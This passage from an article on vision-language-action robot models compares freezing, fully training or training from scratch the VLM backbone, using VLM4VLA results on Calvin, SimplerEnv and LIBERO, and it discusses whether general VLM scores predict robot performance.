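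### What control needs from the VLM

Freezing the VLM's weights preserves all its original abilities, but the robot may be unable to use them. In Driess and colleagues' shirt-folding test, a frozen VLM with a trained action expert had a success rate of 0%, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in the VLM's training. However, SmolVLA, which is also trained with a frozen VLM, completed 67% of LIBERO episodes in Grant and colleagues' tests.

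*VLM4VLA* compares freezing with full training and with training from scratch. Its researchers turned nine VLMs into robot models with the same small output network, which reads the movement from one added token. The robot models received one camera image and the instruction, but no joint angles. In the table, the Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five:

| Starting model and training | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-10 |
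|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| the same, image encoder frozen | 2.82 | 25.5% | – |
| the same, from scratch | 1.77 | 18.2% | – |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| the same, image encoder frozen | 0.50 | 13.3% | – |
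| the same, from scratch | 1.13 | 14.5% | – |

Pre-training helped PaliGemma complete about three times as many Calvin tasks as the same network trained from scratch. But when its image encoder was frozen and couldn't adapt to the task, PaliGemma did worse on Calvin than the network trained from scratch. Freezing the word embeddings made little difference.

One possible reason is that simulated images look unlike photographs. To test this, the researchers first trained Qwen3-VL to predict action tokens from real robot images, then froze its image encoder while training the robot model. Success on SimplerEnv was 27.6% without the first step, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that step, and 45.7% when it was trained. The original image encoder therefore lacked information needed for control, even for real images.

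A VLM's general test scores predicted robot performance on only one of the three benchmarks, Calvin, where the correlation was 0.84. The correlation was −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for LIBERO-10. These values are very imprecise because they are based on nine models. The 95% interval for SimplerEnv runs from about −0.8 to 0.4, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The general scores also came from different tests for different model families, and the researchers lowered some scores to make them comparable.

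Even the strong correlation for Calvin may mostly reflect the difference between the Qwen models and the rest. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the smallest did best on Calvin and LIBERO-10. Extra training on questions about robot scenes didn't help. Training on one such dataset raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on that dataset's test by 60%, but the model's Calvin score fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.76.

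Whether concepts survive is therefore a separate question from whether they help the robot. Merging also suggests this, since π0.5 regained most of its ability to answer questions without improving on LIBERO. But these benchmarks rarely require a concept that the robot data didn't teach. A VLM's knowledge of traffic signs can't help a robot stack cubes, but it might matter a great deal when someone asks the robot to put a carrot on the yield sign.
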